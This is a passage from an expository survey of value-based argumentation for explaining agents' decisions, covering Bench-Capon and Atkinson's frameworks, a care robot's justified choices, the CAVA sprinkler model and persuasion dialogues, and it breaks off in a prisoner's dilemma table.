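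Facts can be uncertain too. If someone claims that Carla was short of insulin, that claim and *supply* attack each other, and no ranking of values decides between them. Each audience therefore has two preferred extensions. A listener who ranks life first can reject *necessity* by choosing to believe in the shortage, while one who ranks property first accepts *necessity* whether or not they believe in it. Bench-Capon concludes that a persuader must either settle the facts beforehand or find an argument that succeeds whatever the facts are.

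### Where the arguments come from

So far, the arguments and their values have simply been given. Atkinson and Bench-Capon generate them with an *argumentation scheme*, a template for an argument that stands until someone raises a good objection. Their scheme for practical reasoning has five elements:

1. In the present circumstances,
2. we should perform this action,
3. to bring about a new situation,
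4. which will realise a goal,
5. which will promote a value.

Separating the goal from the value makes clear what people disagree about. *Abstract Argumentation and Values* (Bench-Capon and Atkinson, 2009) gives the example of Trevor and Katie, who are both going to a conference in Paris. They have the same goal, but Trevor wants to fly because it is quicker and Katie wants to take the train because it is more comfortable.

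The scheme comes with seventeen critical questions, each of which can produce an attack. The main ones fall into three groups.

| What they challenge | Critical questions |
|---|---|
| Facts | Are the circumstances as described? Is the action possible? |
| Consequences | Will the action bring about the new situation? Will that situation realise the goal? Could another action realise it? Might other agents act so that things turn out differently? |
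| Values | Does the goal promote the value? Does the action have a side effect that demotes this value or another? Does it rule out an action that would promote a different value? Is the value legitimate? |

Atkinson and Bench-Capon apply the scheme to a British debate about speed cameras. Many motorists speed and too many people die on the roads (circumstances), so the government should install cameras (action). Motorists will then obey the limits (new situation) and deaths will fall to an acceptable level (goal), which promotes life. One objection, which comes from a critical question about values, is that cameras intrude on privacy and so demote freedom. Educating motorists would also save lives, but it demotes the government's budget. The model's fourth value is compliance with the law.

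Suppose everyone accepts that cameras will slow motorists down and that slower driving saves lives. If the government ranks its values budget, life, freedom, compliance, in that order, it installs cameras. It still accepts the argument about privacy, but thinks saving lives justifies the loss of privacy. If it moves freedom above life but keeps budget first, it does nothing, because it can't afford education and won't accept cameras.

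If the government ranks freedom first, then budget, life and compliance, it again does nothing, because budget still outranks life and the objection about cost therefore defeats the case for education. Atkinson and Bench-Capon also claim that this order leads to education, which contradicts their own rule. The government would choose education if it ranked freedom first, then life, then budget. A reader can catch this error because the arguments, their values and the ranking are all written down.

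Now suppose motorists will keep speeding despite the cameras. A government with the original ranking still installs them, but now it does so because they benefit the budget. Someone who sees only the cameras can't tell which argument persuaded the government.

Atkinson and Bench-Capon also apply value rankings to experiments with people. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and both get nothing if the other player, the responder, refuses. In one set of results they cite, about half of the responders refused offers below 30%. In their model, a responder may refuse because they feel insulted and rank their own contentment above money, or because they rank equality above both. They report that value profiles for cooperative, trading and solitary ways of life predicted behaviour very close to what researchers had observed in 15 small-scale societies. This suggests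 that rankings can describe how groups behave, but it doesn't show that the players reasoned from those rankings, especially as different rankings can lead to the same refusal.

### What one ranking cannot settle

A ranking can't decide between arguments that serve the same value. Bench-Capon's earlier paper *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* (2002) compares a cycle of two such arguments to a dilemma and a cycle of three to a paradox, because no audience can accept any of the three. If one of the three serves a different value from the other two, every audience accepts that one. Bench-Capon regards a cycle with a single value as a sign of faulty reasoning, which people should correct before they argue about values.

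Two agents can reason correctly and still offer arguments that attack each other and appeal to the same value. One of the food-bank agents understands fairness as equal shares and the other as meeting need, so each would argue from fairness for a different allocation of parcels. They can break this cycle of attacks by replacing "fairness" with two values, equal shares and need, which each agent can then rank. A cycle like this can be a useful sign that a value's name covers more than one meaning.

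Trevor and Katie's journey also contains such a cycle. Both would be bored alone, so avoiding boredom is the basis of one argument for taking the train together and another for flying together. Trevor ranks avoiding boredom first, then speed, then comfort, which leaves him with two preferred extensions. Bench-Capon and Atkinson suggest that he could choose the plane because it is also faster. That is sensible, but the defeat rule doesn't include that comparison, since it allows each argument only one value.

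Kaci and van der Torre let arguments serve several values. The simple rule then breaks down: if one argument serves health and thrift and its rival serves only health, it is unclear which values to compare. They therefore treat "health is preferred to thrift" as a statement about two sets of arguments, which can mean at least three things:

- every argument for health is preferred to every argument for thrift;
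- at least one argument for health is preferred to every argument for thrift;
- every argument for health is preferred to at least one argument for thrift.

The recipient also needs a way to rank arguments that the statement doesn't mention. Suppose an agent says only that it ranks health above thrift, and the family must choose between discounted pizza, which promotes thrift, and curry, which promotes taste. Kaci and van der Torre's *optimistic* method ranks every argument as high as the statement allows. This puts taste level with health and above thrift, so curry wins. Their *pessimistic* method ranks every argument as low as possible, which puts taste level with thrift, so neither dinner wins. Two recipients of the same honest message could therefore reach different conclusions unless they agreed on the method.

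A value-based framework also doesn't take into account how much an option promotes a value. If efficiency ranks first, the framework would choose the city-centre route for the driver who preferred the motorway, however little time that saved. Several arguments for lower-ranked values can't together outweigh one for a higher-ranked value. The framework suits agents that let the more important value decide, but it would misrepresent the reasoning of an agent that adds up weighted scores.

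### The cost of considering every audience

Once the ranking is fixed, a program can find the accepted arguments in a number of steps proportional to the number of arguments and attacks. Determining whether *some* audience or *every* audience would accept an argument is much harder. With k values there are k! complete rankings, which is 120 for five values and 3,628,800 for ten.

Bench-Capon and colleagues prove that deciding subjective acceptance, meaning whether an argument is accepted under at least one ranking, is NP-complete. A program can quickly check a proposed ranking, but no known method always finds a suitable one quickly. Deciding objective acceptance, meaning whether the argument is accepted under every ranking, is co-NP-complete, and no known method always does this quickly either.

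The proof translates logical formulas into value-based frameworks. Each true-or-false variable becomes a ring of four arguments with two alternating values, and ranking one value above the other represents setting the variable to true. A fast way to find an audience would therefore also be a fast way to find out whether such formulas can be true. These hard cases need two new values for every variable, but real disputes often involve fewer values. Atkinson and Bench-Capon describe a model of seven property-law cases that has more than twenty arguments but only five values, so a computer can easily try all 120 rankings.

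The reverse problem, finding a ranking from the arguments an agent accepts, is easier. Given *all* the accepted arguments, an algorithm by Bench-Capon and colleagues finds a ranking that produces exactly that set, or reports that none exists. Whenever one accepted argument attacks another, the agent must rank the value of the attacked argument higher. The algorithm collects these comparisons, checks that they are consistent, and then checks that the accepted arguments defeat all the others. Its running time grows with the square of the number of arguments.

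An observer who hears only that an agent accepts *necessity* cannot tell how it ranks life and property. If the agent reports that it accepts *necessity*, *ownership* and *poverty*, the observer can infer that it ranks life above property, since *ownership* attacks *necessity* and the agent accepts both. This inference works only if the agent and the observer use the same arguments, attacks and value labels.

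### Arguing about the ranking itself

The discussion so far treats an audience's ranking as fixed. Searle objected that people typically form their preferences through practical reasoning rather than starting with them. In an example from Bench-Capon and Atkinson, Katie may at first care more about avoiding boredom than about comfort, but change her mind once she sees that this ranking could mean flying. Bench-Capon and colleagues respond with a dialogue procedure in which people begin with arguments they want to accept or reject, and a ranking emerges as they defend those choices.

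In *Reasoning about preferences in argumentation frameworks*, Modgil instead makes preferences themselves open to argument. In his *extended argumentation frameworks*, an argument can attack either another argument or an attack between arguments. In Hal's case, the claim "life matters more than property" attacks the attack from *ownership* on *necessity*. The claim "property matters more than life" attacks the attack from *poverty* on *compensation*. The two claims also attack each other. Without further arguments, there are two preferred extensions, which match the two audiences.

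Suppose someone argues that Carla can replace her insulin, but nobody can replace Hal. This attacks the claim that property matters more than life. The claim that life matters more then stands, so Hal may take the insulin and need not pay. Anyone who disagrees now has a specific reason to answer, not just a ranking that differs from their own.

Existing methods of calculation work for Modgil's frameworks. In *Integrating Object and Meta-Level Value Based Argumentation*, Modgil and Bench-Capon rewrite these value-based arguments as an ordinary Dung framework and prove that the translation is sound and complete. The rewritten framework treats statements such as "*ownership* holds", "*ownership* does not hold" and "*ownership* defeats *necessity*" as arguments. A claim about preferences attacks the statement that one argument defeats another, so every attack is on an argument. According to Bench-Capon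 and Atkinson, an argument is subjectively acceptable exactly when its counterpart belongs to at least one preferred extension of the rewritten framework, and objectively acceptable exactly when it belongs to all of them.

*Abstract Argumentation with Conditional Preferences* (Bernreiter, Dvořák and Woltran, 2022) lets preferences depend on the situation by allowing each set of arguments to have its own preference relation. It also shows that its frameworks can represent value-based ones. The town whose priorities change between slump and boom could state both rankings in one such framework.

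None of this forces people to agree. In Bench-Capon and Atkinson's extended version of the Paris example, Trevor's ranking and Katie's ranking appear as separate arguments that don't attack each other, because each traveller is free to keep their own. People can also dispute an argument for a ranking. Someone might reply to the point about replaceable insulin that if people could take it without paying, fewer diabetics would keep a spare supply, and the next person in Hal's position would die. If neither side can defeat the other's point, there are two preferred extensions again. But the dispute has moved from whether life matters more than property to whether a duty to pay protects future patients, which is partly a question of fact.

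## Deriving an explanation from an agent's decision

The arguments about Hal came from legal theorists, and those about speed cameras from people working through a scheme. An agent that makes many decisions a day has to build its arguments itself, from the same data it uses to decide. *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (Liao, Anderson and Anderson, 2018) shows how a care robot could do this when its priorities come from ethicists' judgements.

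### The robot and the refused medication

The robot looks after an elderly patient. It can charge its battery, remind the patient to take medication, engage the patient if they have not moved for a long time, warn the patient that it will notify an overseer, notify the overseer, or go back to looking for tasks. In the paper's example, the medication is due and the patient has refused it after a reminder. The robot's battery is full, and it has not yet warned the patient.

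The robot compares actions by seven duties, such as minimising harm to the patient. These duties play the part of values. A decision tree takes ten yes-or-no perceptions as input and scores each action on each duty. A score of 1 means that the action satisfies the duty to some degree and 2 that it satisfies it to a high degree, while negative scores mark violations. The researchers derive the tree from examples that the project's ethicist provides. Four duties matter most in this situation:

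| Action | Maintain readiness | Minimise harm | Maximise good | Respect autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Remind | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Engage | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Warn | 0 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Notify | 0 | 1 | −1 | −2 |
| Seek task | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The other three duties are to honour commitments, minimise non-interaction and prevent persistent immobility. Every action scores zero on these duties, except a second reminder, which scores −1 on honouring commitments.

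The robot doesn't add up these scores. It uses a learned *principle* π, which is a list of ten clauses. Each clause u sets a lower bound u(d) for every duty d. If v(a, d) is the score of action a on duty d, then a is preferable to b when

$$v(a,d) - v(b,d) \ge u(d) \quad \text{for every duty } d$$

holds for at least one clause. Two of the ten are enough to pick the winner here:

- *Clause 5* prefers an action that is no worse on any duty, except that it may be up to 1 worse on readiness.
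- *Clause 7* prefers an action that is at least 1 better on minimising harm, provided that it is at most 1 worse on commitments, at most 2 worse on good to the patient, and no worse on immobility. It sets no effective limit for the other three duties.

Warning and notifying differ only on autonomy, where warning is better by 1, so clause 5 ranks warning above notifying. Warning is better than charging by 2 on harm, so clause 7 ranks it above charging. Clause 7 also ranks warning above seeking a task, but only just, because warning is exactly 2 worse on good to the patient. The robot therefore warns the patient.

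The program GenEth learned the clauses from pairs of actions on which ethicists agreed. It started with every bound so low that any action counted as preferable to any other. It then raised selected bounds until none of the choices the ethicists rejected satisfied any clause, while every choice they approved still satisfied at least one. The principle therefore fits all the training cases, though the ethicists might disagree with it in a new one. It can also express trade-offs that a fixed ranking of duties can't, since a duty may be decisive in one comparison and irrelevant in another.

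### Ten arguments for one decision

Liao and colleagues turn this decision into arguments using *assumption-based argumentation*, in which an argument applies rules to assumptions to reach a conclusion. One argument attacks another by concluding the opposite of one of the other's assumptions. For the robot, each assumption is that an action's consequences (its row of scores) are acceptable. Reminding and engaging satisfy no duty, so neither has an argument.

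One kind of rule leads from acceptable consequences to the action. The other leads from the acceptable consequences of one action, together with a clause that prefers it to a second action, to the conclusion that the second is not acceptable. They produce ten arguments:

| Argument | Premises | Conclusion | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | Charging is acceptable | Charge | – |
| X2 | Warning is acceptable | Warn | – |
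| X3 | Notifying is acceptable | Notify | – |
| X4 | Seeking a task is acceptable | Seek task | – |
| X5 | Warning is acceptable; clause 7 | Charging is not acceptable | X1 |
| X6 | Notifying is acceptable; clause 7 | Charging is not acceptable | X1 |
| X7 | Seeking a task is acceptable; clause 4 | Charging is not acceptable | X1 |
| X8 | Warning is acceptable; clause 5 | Notifying is not acceptable | X3, X6, X10 |
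| X9 | Warning is acceptable; clause 7 | Seeking a task is not acceptable | X4, X7 |
| X10 | Notifying is acceptable; clause 7 | Seeking a task is not acceptable | X4, X7 |

No argument attacks the assumption that warning is acceptable. X2, X5, X8 and X9 are therefore accepted, and together they defeat the other six. The grounded extension and the only preferred extension both consist of these four.

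The explanation for the warning is that X2 stands because nothing attacks it. The explanation for not charging is that X5 attacks X1, and both of X5's premises, clause 7 and the consequences of warning, stand. In Liao and colleagues' wording, satisfying the duty to minimise harm to degree 1, even while violating autonomy to degree 1, is preferable to satisfying readiness to degree 1. They leave out the duty "good to the patient" because warning and charging violate it equally.

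This wording wrongly suggests that the robot weighed the patient's loss of autonomy and found it small enough. Clause 7 has no effective limit for autonomy, so even the greatest possible loss would not have made charging preferable. A patient who objects to being threatened with a report would want to know that. Autonomy affected the decision only by making the warning preferable to notifying the overseer at once. The premises of X5 and X8 contain all of this, so a better translation into words could include it.

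Liao and colleagues prove that an action is one of the robot's top choices exactly when the argument for it belongs to at least one extension. They assume in the proof that the first action in the sorted list is preferable to all the others, not just to the next one. The definition of a principle does not guarantee this. A learned principle could rank charging above warning, warning above notifying, and notifying above charging. Each action could then come first in a sorted list, but the three arguments would defeat one another in a circle, and no extension would contain any of them. The robot's preferences in the example contain no such circle.

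The explanation also takes the scores as given. The arguments don't explain why returning to look for tasks does a patient good when she has just refused her medication. They also don't identify the ethicists' judgements that led to clause 7. Liao and colleagues leave linking the clause to those judgements for future work, and that link would help anyone who wanted to dispute the clause.

### When the sensors disagree

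The same method can explain what the robot takes to be true. Suppose its sensors report that the battery is low, fully charged and abnormal. In one argument, the low reading implies that the battery isn't full. In another, the full reading implies that the battery isn't low, on the assumption that the battery is normal. The abnormality report defeats that assumption, so the robot concludes that the battery is low.

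Charging now scores 2 on readiness instead of 1. Liao and colleagues write that the rules for comparing actions stay the same, but one more rule follows from their own numbers. Charging is now 3 better than seeking a task on readiness and 2 worse on good to the patient, which is exactly what clause 9 requires for it to be preferable. Under clause 4, seeking a task is still preferable to charging. Each is therefore preferable to the other, and by the paper's definition the robot has no ethical justification for choosing between them. Warning is still preferable to both, so the decision doesn't change. But if warning and notifying were unavailable, an explanation based on the old rules would wrongly identify a clear winner.

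### CAVA's map from outcomes to values

The decision tree doesn't show how the robot's duties relate to the world. *CAVA* (Contextual Argumentation for Value-based Assessment), by McKinlay, Hoffmann and colleagues, includes this link in its model. Its running example is an automatic garden sprinkler.

| Part of the model | What it contains | In the sprinkler, when dry |
|---|---|---|
| Values | Abstract factors in a decision | Functioning (keeping the garden watered) and conservation (not wasting water) |
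| Features, with their possible states | Things the agent can measure | Garden: watered or not watered. Water use: some or none |
| Options | The choices available | Activate or don't activate |
| Outcomes | The state that each option gives each feature | Activating: watered, some. Not activating: not watered, none |
| Influences | Links from features to values, and from values to more abstract values | Garden → functioning → root. Water use → conservation → root |
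| Perspectives | Preferences at a given value | Functioning: watered over not watered. Conservation: none over some. Root: functioning over conservation |

The influences never form a loop, and they all end at a *root value*, where the designer stops modelling more abstract values. The root can stand for one ultimate value, such as utility, or for several incomparable values. Each perspective is a partial order.

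In CAVA, a context is a set of changes to the model and the conditions under which they apply. These changes can add or remove any part of the model, including values and features, whereas Osman and d'Inverno's taxonomy handles a new context by changing only the importance of its nodes. The default context has no conditions, so it always applies. If two contexts conflict and one has all the conditions of the other plus some more, the more specific one takes precedence.

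In the rain context, the garden will now be watered even if the sprinkler stays off, and the root no longer ranks functioning above conservation. McKinlay and colleagues reason that the sprinkler need not prioritize functioning when the rain ensures it.

This method can't combine two conflicting contexts if neither is more specific. Suppose the designer adds one context that puts functioning first for a newly sown lawn, and another that puts conservation first during a drought. When someone sows a lawn during a drought, both contexts apply and the model is undefined. Adding a third context for "new lawn in a drought" wouldn't help, because the first two would still apply and conflict. The designer would have to rewrite one of the first two, for example by limiting the drought context to established lawns.

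### Four arguments about a sprinkler

An argument in CAVA consists of an option, a feature and a chain of influences from that feature to the root. The sprinkler has two options and two chains, so it has four arguments.

| Argument | Option | Chain | Outcome when dry | Outcome in rain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | Activate | Garden → functioning → root | Watered | Watered |
| A2 | Don't activate | Garden → functioning → root | Not watered | Watered |
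| A3 | Activate | Water use → conservation → root | Some | Some |
| A4 | Don't activate | Water use → conservation → root | None | None |

The model builds an argument for every combination, including poor ones such as A3, which supports activating the sprinkler on the grounds that it uses water. Attacks between arguments eliminate the poor ones. Two arguments can conflict where their chains meet, if the model has a perspective there. The perspective compares the two outcomes if the chains meet through the same feature, or the two values if they arrive from different values. If the chains meet in several places, the comparison starts at the least abstract meeting point.

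An argument is *acceptable* if it attacks every argument that attacks it. In Dung's framework, another member of an accepted set could defend it, but here it has to defend itself. An option is *credulously acceptable* if it has at least one acceptable argument. It is *sceptically acceptable* if every acceptable argument for a different option is still acceptable when this option is swapped in. McKinlay and colleagues regard such an option as ideal because it satisfies every value that has an acceptable argument. Liao and colleagues use "sceptically" for an argument that belongs to every extension, so an agent that sends the word to another should include its definition.

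When the weather is dry, A1 attacks A2 because a watered garden is better for functioning than a dry one. A4 attacks A3 because using no water is better for conservation than using some. A1 and A4 meet only at the root, where functioning has priority, so A1 attacks A4. None of these attacks is mutual, and only A1 survives. Activating is sceptically acceptable, and the explanation is the chain in A1: the sprinkler should run because it will water the garden, which serves functioning.

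In rain, A4 still attacks A3, so A3 fails. The garden is watered under both options, so functioning gives no reason to prefer A1 to A2. The root no longer has a perspective, so A1 and A4 don't conflict. A1, A2 and A4 are all acceptable.

Activating is therefore credulously acceptable because of A1. It isn't sceptically acceptable, because swapping it into A4 gives A3, which failed. Not activating passes the test, because swapping it into A1 gives A2, which is acceptable. The sprinkler should stay off. The explanation, drawn from A2 and A4 together, is that the garden gets its water anyway and no tap water is used.

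### Checking the attacks

In their account of the rain, McKinlay and colleagues write that A1 does not attack A2, because functioning gives no preference for A1. Their printed definition has a different test. It lets an argument attack unless the perspective prefers the *other* argument. When the outcomes are equal it prefers neither, so A1 and A2 attack each other. The definition also doesn't require the two arguments to support different options. Applied literally, it produces these attacks:

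| Pair | When dry | In rain |
|---|---|---|
| A1 and A2 | A1 attacks A2 | Each attacks the other |
| A3 and A4 | A4 attacks A3 | A4 attacks A3 |
| A1 and A4 | A1 attacks A4 | None |
| A2 and A3 | A2 attacks A3 | None |
| A1 and A3 (both activate) | A1 attacks A3 | None |
| A2 and A4 (both don't activate) | A2 attacks A4 | None |

The paper's results don't change. In dry weather, A1 is still the only unattacked argument. In rain, A1 and A2 each counter the other's attack, so both remain acceptable.

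The difference between the attacks in the paper's text and those in its definition would matter to a second agent that ran the list of attacks through a standard argumentation program. In the rain example, the attacks in the text give a grounded extension of A1, A2 and A4. The attacks in the definition leave only A4 in the grounded extension, because A1 and A2 block each other. One of the preferred extensions would then contain A1 and A4, which support opposite options. Two agents that exchange CAVA arguments therefore have to agree on both the rule for attacks and the rule for acceptance.

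Attacks between arguments for the same option can remove good reasons from an explanation. Suppose a meal planner uses CAVA with health above thrift at the root, and soup is both healthier and cheaper than pizza. The argument that soup is healthy attacks the argument that soup is cheap, but not vice versa. The planner still chooses soup, but thrift drops out of the explanation, even though soup's lower price is a true and undisputed reason to choose it.

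Allowing attacks only between different options wouldn't solve this. The health argument for pizza is bad, since pizza is less healthy than soup, but it still outranks the thrift argument for soup at the root. The health argument for soup defeats the one for pizza, and in Dung's framework this would reinstate the thrift argument. In CAVA it doesn't, because each argument has to defend itself.

With a full ranking at the root, only the highest value can therefore affect the decision. McKinlay and colleagues say that the root's perspective may be empty or limited so that it doesn't defeat arguments trivially. Because lower values have no effect under a full ranking, their rain context has to change the ranking as well as the facts. If it changed only the facts, A1 and A2 would tie on functioning, and A1 would still attack A4. Both options would then be sceptically acceptable, and the sprinkler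 could run in the rain. A person with the same priorities would leave it off, since running it would use water without benefiting the garden. CAVA can't use the lower value to break the tie, so the designer deletes the priority. An observer comparing the two models might wrongly conclude that the owner cares less about the garden when it rains.

Sadowski and Chudziak (2026), in *From Contexts to Values*, studied frameworks in which each context switches individual attacks between arguments on or off. They found that one assignment of values to arguments, with a separate ranking of those values for each context, can rarely produce the same pattern of attacks. The chance that it can falls quickly as the number of contexts grows.

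In the sprinkler example, A2's attack on A1 fails in dry weather and succeeds in rain under the printed definition. Both arguments serve the value of functioning, and in Bench-Capon's framework an attack between two arguments for the same value always succeeds, so no new ranking could make it fail. An agent that wants another to follow its choices across contexts will often have to send more than a ranking for each context.

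### Explaining a plan with several steps

A sprinkler makes one choice at a time, but many agents have to justify a sequence of actions. *Value-based Practical Reasoning*, by Luo, Liao and Gabbay, represents these sequences in a modal logic, with statements such as "after this action, the robot is at the pharmacy". A program can then check which sequences reach the goal and which values each step promotes or demotes.

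Their robot has to buy medicine for its user. It ranks safety first, its own good condition second and privacy third, and it has three routes:

- The first cuts through a neighbour's garden, which demotes privacy.
- The second keeps to the normal path, which promotes privacy, but crosses the road away from the crosswalk, which demotes safety.
- The third keeps to the path and promotes safety on the way across, but then leads through water, which demotes the robot's good condition.

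Each value that a route promotes gives an argument for that route, and each value it demotes gives a *blocking argument* against it. Arguments for different routes attack each other, and so do arguments for and against the same route. The ranking of values determines which attacks succeed, as in Bench-Capon's framework. The robot takes the third route because the argument from safety defeats the blocking argument about water and every argument for another route.

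Arguments for the same route don't attack each other, so the accepted set includes both reasons for the third route, safety and privacy. It also includes the objections to the other two routes. This helps a user who asks "why not the shortcut?" more than a CAVA explanation that names only the highest value. However, only a supporting argument can select a plan. If the shortcut were the only way to the pharmacy, the robot would have no plan to recommend, even though its user needs the medicine and the shortcut would compromise only a neighbour's privacy.

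Teze, Perelló-Moragues and colleagues (2019), in *Practical reasoning using values*, instead use arguments to settle the facts and a value ranking to compare the plans. In their example, a policy-maker wants to raise the income of farmers in a dry region. One plan is to subsidise fertiliser and then control its use. The second step is possible only if somebody supervises how farmers apply the fertiliser.

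Monthly inspections in a low-rainfall zone are a reason to think somebody does, and low spending on training is a reason to think nobody does. The first argument defeats the second because it uses more specific information. The formalism is *defeasible logic programming*, in which a conclusion stands only if its argument survives after all counterarguments, replies to them, and so on are considered.

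The rival plan is to modernise irrigation, which requires clean water. The paper's description of the starting point doesn't establish that the water is clean, so suppose that it is. Both plans promote economic development, but only the fertiliser plan also promotes workers' well-being and environmental protection. The policy-maker ranks environmental protection above economic development and leaves well-being unranked.

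Teze and colleagues offer several criteria for comparing such sets of values. One prefers a plan if, for each value that the other promotes, it promotes a value at least as important, and if it also promotes something that the other can't match. By this criterion the fertiliser plan wins. (The paper credits a different criterion, but that one would require well-being to be at least as important as economic development, which nobody has said.)

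The fertiliser plan's victory is questionable because the formalism records the values an action promotes but not those it demotes. Subsidised fertiliser pollutes the water, and controls then clean it up. The plan gets credit for protecting the environment, although it leaves the water no cleaner than the irrigation plan does. Blocking arguments like those of Luo and colleagues would at least record the pollution.

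Teze and colleagues offer a useful way to shorten a statement of values. They arrange values in a tree and let the agent rank only values that share a parent. If economic development is a kind of social well-being, and the agent ranks environmental protection above social well-being, a recipient with the same tree can infer that the agent also ranks environmental protection above economic development. The agent can send a few general priorities instead of a long list of specific ones.

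### From one agent to several

McKinlay and colleagues describe CAVA as interpretable by both people and autonomous agents, but they have not tested it with either. They report no software implementation and no version for several agents. They leave negotiation, the aggregation of values, and agents that look for a good enough option instead of the best one to future work. Luo and colleagues also leave the actions of other agents to future work, and Liao and colleagues plan to add dialogues in which a user could question the robot's arguments.

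Other researchers have begun to build frameworks for several parties. In *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making* (2026), each agent judges for itself how strongly a proposition promotes or violates a value, and ignores effects below its own threshold. Each agent therefore builds its own argumentation framework, and the group accepts the arguments in every agent's grounded extension. *The Jiminy Advisor* proposes a "moral council" that uses argumentation to bring stakeholders such as end users and regulators into agreement. The council also explains the outcome, because stakeholders may not know what the others asked for.

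All the single-agent methods here need options, outcomes and priorities that a program can read, which an agent built on a language model usually lacks. *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (Dejl, Williams and Toni, 2026) describes earlier systems that add argumentation to a language model's output, so that users can inspect the reasons and contest a wrong decision. Those systems handled only yes-or-no choices fixed in advance, and users could contest only one decision at a time. They could not have handled the care robot's choice among six actions, and a patient who successfully contested one warning would not have changed the rule behind the next.

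## Dialogue between agents that rank values differently

A single explanation gives the listener no chance to answer. Suppose the meal planner says it chose soup because soup is healthy, and the mother replies that pizza is cheaper tonight. If the planner keeps to soup without disputing the price, it must rank health above thrift. If it replies that the pizza offer ended yesterday, it has answered with a fact, and she learns nothing about its ranking. Each objection that a speaker dismisses without rebutting reveals how the speaker ranks two values, and a long enough exchange can reveal the part of each side's ranking that matters to the dispute.

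### A game of persuasion

Bench-Capon's *Agreeing to Differ* treats such an exchange as a game between a defender, who makes a claim, and a challenger, who tries to defeat it. Either player can use COUNTER to attack the other's last argument. A challenger with no counter left can use BACKUP to return to an earlier argument and attack it differently. A defender in trouble can use RETRACT to withdraw everything except the claim and start again. Only the challenger can use the fourth move, VALUE, which declares that one value outranks another and so cancels attacks that go against this ranking.

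Here is the game for Hal, the diabetic who took Carla's insulin:

| Player | Move | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Defender | Claim | *Necessity*: Hal may take the insulin to save his life |
| Challenger | COUNTER | *Danger*: taking it endangers Carla's life |
| Defender | COUNTER | *Compensation*: if Hal compensates Carla, she is in no danger |
| Challenger | VALUE | Life outranks property |

*Compensation* serves property and *danger* serves life, so the challenger's last move cancels the defender's reply, and the defender has no other. The challenger could not have used *poverty*, the argument that nobody should die for being poor, because it serves life and the rules forbid returning to a value once a line of argument has moved on to another. This restriction doesn't affect the outcome, because if life outranks property, *compensation* has already failed against *danger*, and if property outranks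 life, *poverty* would fail against *compensation*.

By the end, the challenger has revealed a preference and the defender has revealed none. This suits persuasion, which has to work with the listener's ranking. Bench-Capon accepts that a defender may have to use reasoning it doesn't find persuasive, and thinks this can still be sincere because the defender believes the claim on other grounds. But an agent that wants to communicate its own values needs to do more than persuade. If a care robot persuades a thrifty patient to take her medication by pointing out what a hospital stay costs, she may conclude that the robot's reason for reminding her was to save money.

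The challenger's declaration is not fully reliable either, since a challenger may pick whatever ranking defeats the claim. The defender can therefore be sure of winning only if the claim is acceptable under every ranking. To remedy this, Bench-Capon suggests having both players defend something. Suppose the challenger wants to maintain that Hal must pay. To protect *compensation* from *poverty*, the challenger has to rank property above life. *Compensation* then defeats *danger*, so the challenger has to accept that Hal may take the insulin. The defender needs *compensation* to protect *necessity*, and so has to accept that Hal must pay. Each has persuaded the other, and neither could change rankings between arguments.

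### Rankings that emerge from the exchange

The dialogue procedure that Bench-Capon and colleagues designed for people without a fixed ranking divides the arguments into those a person wants to keep, those the person wants to reject, and optional ones. A proponent puts forward the desired arguments and first declares any preferences needed to stop them defeating one another. An opponent then raises objections one at a time, and the proponent uses the first of these replies that is available:

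1. Add an optional argument that defeats the objection under the preferences declared so far.
2. Declare that the value under attack outranks the value of the objection.
3. Add an optional argument that defeats the objection, along with the preference it needs in order to do so.
4. Add an argument that conflicts with the proponent's own position, along with preferences that let them stand together.

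Bench-Capon and colleagues prove that if the opponent runs out of objections, the proponent's arguments form a position that someone with the declared preferences can defend. They also prove that whenever such a position exists, some run of the dialogue reaches it. The order of the replies preserves the proponent's later choices and reveals little more about the ranking to the listener than the defence requires.

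Their version of Hal's case has four values: Hal's life, Carla's life, Hal's money and Carla's money. Suppose both have money, Hal wants to take the insulin, and Carla wants compensation. The opponent objects that taking the insulin costs Carla money, and the proponent replies that Hal's life outranks Carla's money. The opponent then objects that compensation costs Hal money, and the proponent replies that Carla's life outranks Hal's money. No objections remain, so the dialogue ends in agreement. Hal and Carla can both accept these two preferences even if each ranks their own life above the other's life and their own money above the other's money, and neither has had to mention that disagreement.

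If Hal also wants to keep his money, he has to declare that he ranks it above Carla's. Carla then knows that he favours himself, but not whether he would put his money above her life.

Bench-Capon and colleagues then use the procedure to locate the disagreement between the legal theorists Coleman and Christie when Hal has no money. Coleman wants to conclude that Hal should leave the insulin, and Christie that he should take it. Coleman's dialogue produces a preference for Carla's life over Hal's money, and Christie's produces a preference for Hal's life over Carla's money. The researchers conclude that the two men differ over whose interests to favour. But Hal and Carla could both accept these two preferences. The positions as printed differ over whether Carla has money. Coleman's includes the claim that she has none, while Christie's includes the claim that she has some and can buy more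 insulin.

Once both theorists accept that Carla has no money, the procedure does find a difference of ranking:

- *Proponent, for Christie*: Hal should take the insulin to save his life.
- *Opponent*: He should not, because Carla may die without it.
- *Proponent*: Hal's life outranks Carla's.

Christie has no other reply, since neither Hal nor Carla can pay for more insulin. Coleman has to reject the last line, or his own objection fails. He doesn't have to rank Carla's life higher, since an attack also succeeds when the audience ranks neither value above the other. The dispute is therefore about whether Hal's life may count for more than Carla's.

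Such a point is harder to find in large disputes. Bench-Capon and colleagues call two audiences "at issue" over an argument if it is acceptable under some full ranking of values compatible with the first audience's preferences, but under none compatible with the second's. No known method can always determine quickly whether two audiences are at issue, even when each has declared only one preference.

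### Choosing without knowing the other's ranking

An agent sometimes has to act before it can ask another agent about its values. In *Value Based Reasoning and the Actions of Others*, Atkinson and Bench-Capon criticise earlier methods, including their own, for arguing from the combination of actions the agent hopes for. The argument "We should cooperate, because we will both gain" is open to the objection that the other player may not cooperate, which the agent can answer only by guessing that player's values. They instead evaluate each of the agent's actions against everything the other player might do.

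They apply this to two games that they class as public goods games, the prisoner's dilemma and the ultimatum game. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players who cooperate get 3 each and two who defect get 1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Atkinson and Bench-Capon count gains and losses from 1, the amount a defector is sure of. If p is the probability that the other player cooperates, their numbers give these expected values:

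| What the agent values | Cooperate | Defect | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own money | 3p − 1 | 4p | Defect, whatever p is |
| Also the other's money, at half weight | 2p + 1 | 3.5p | Cooperate if p is below 2/3 |
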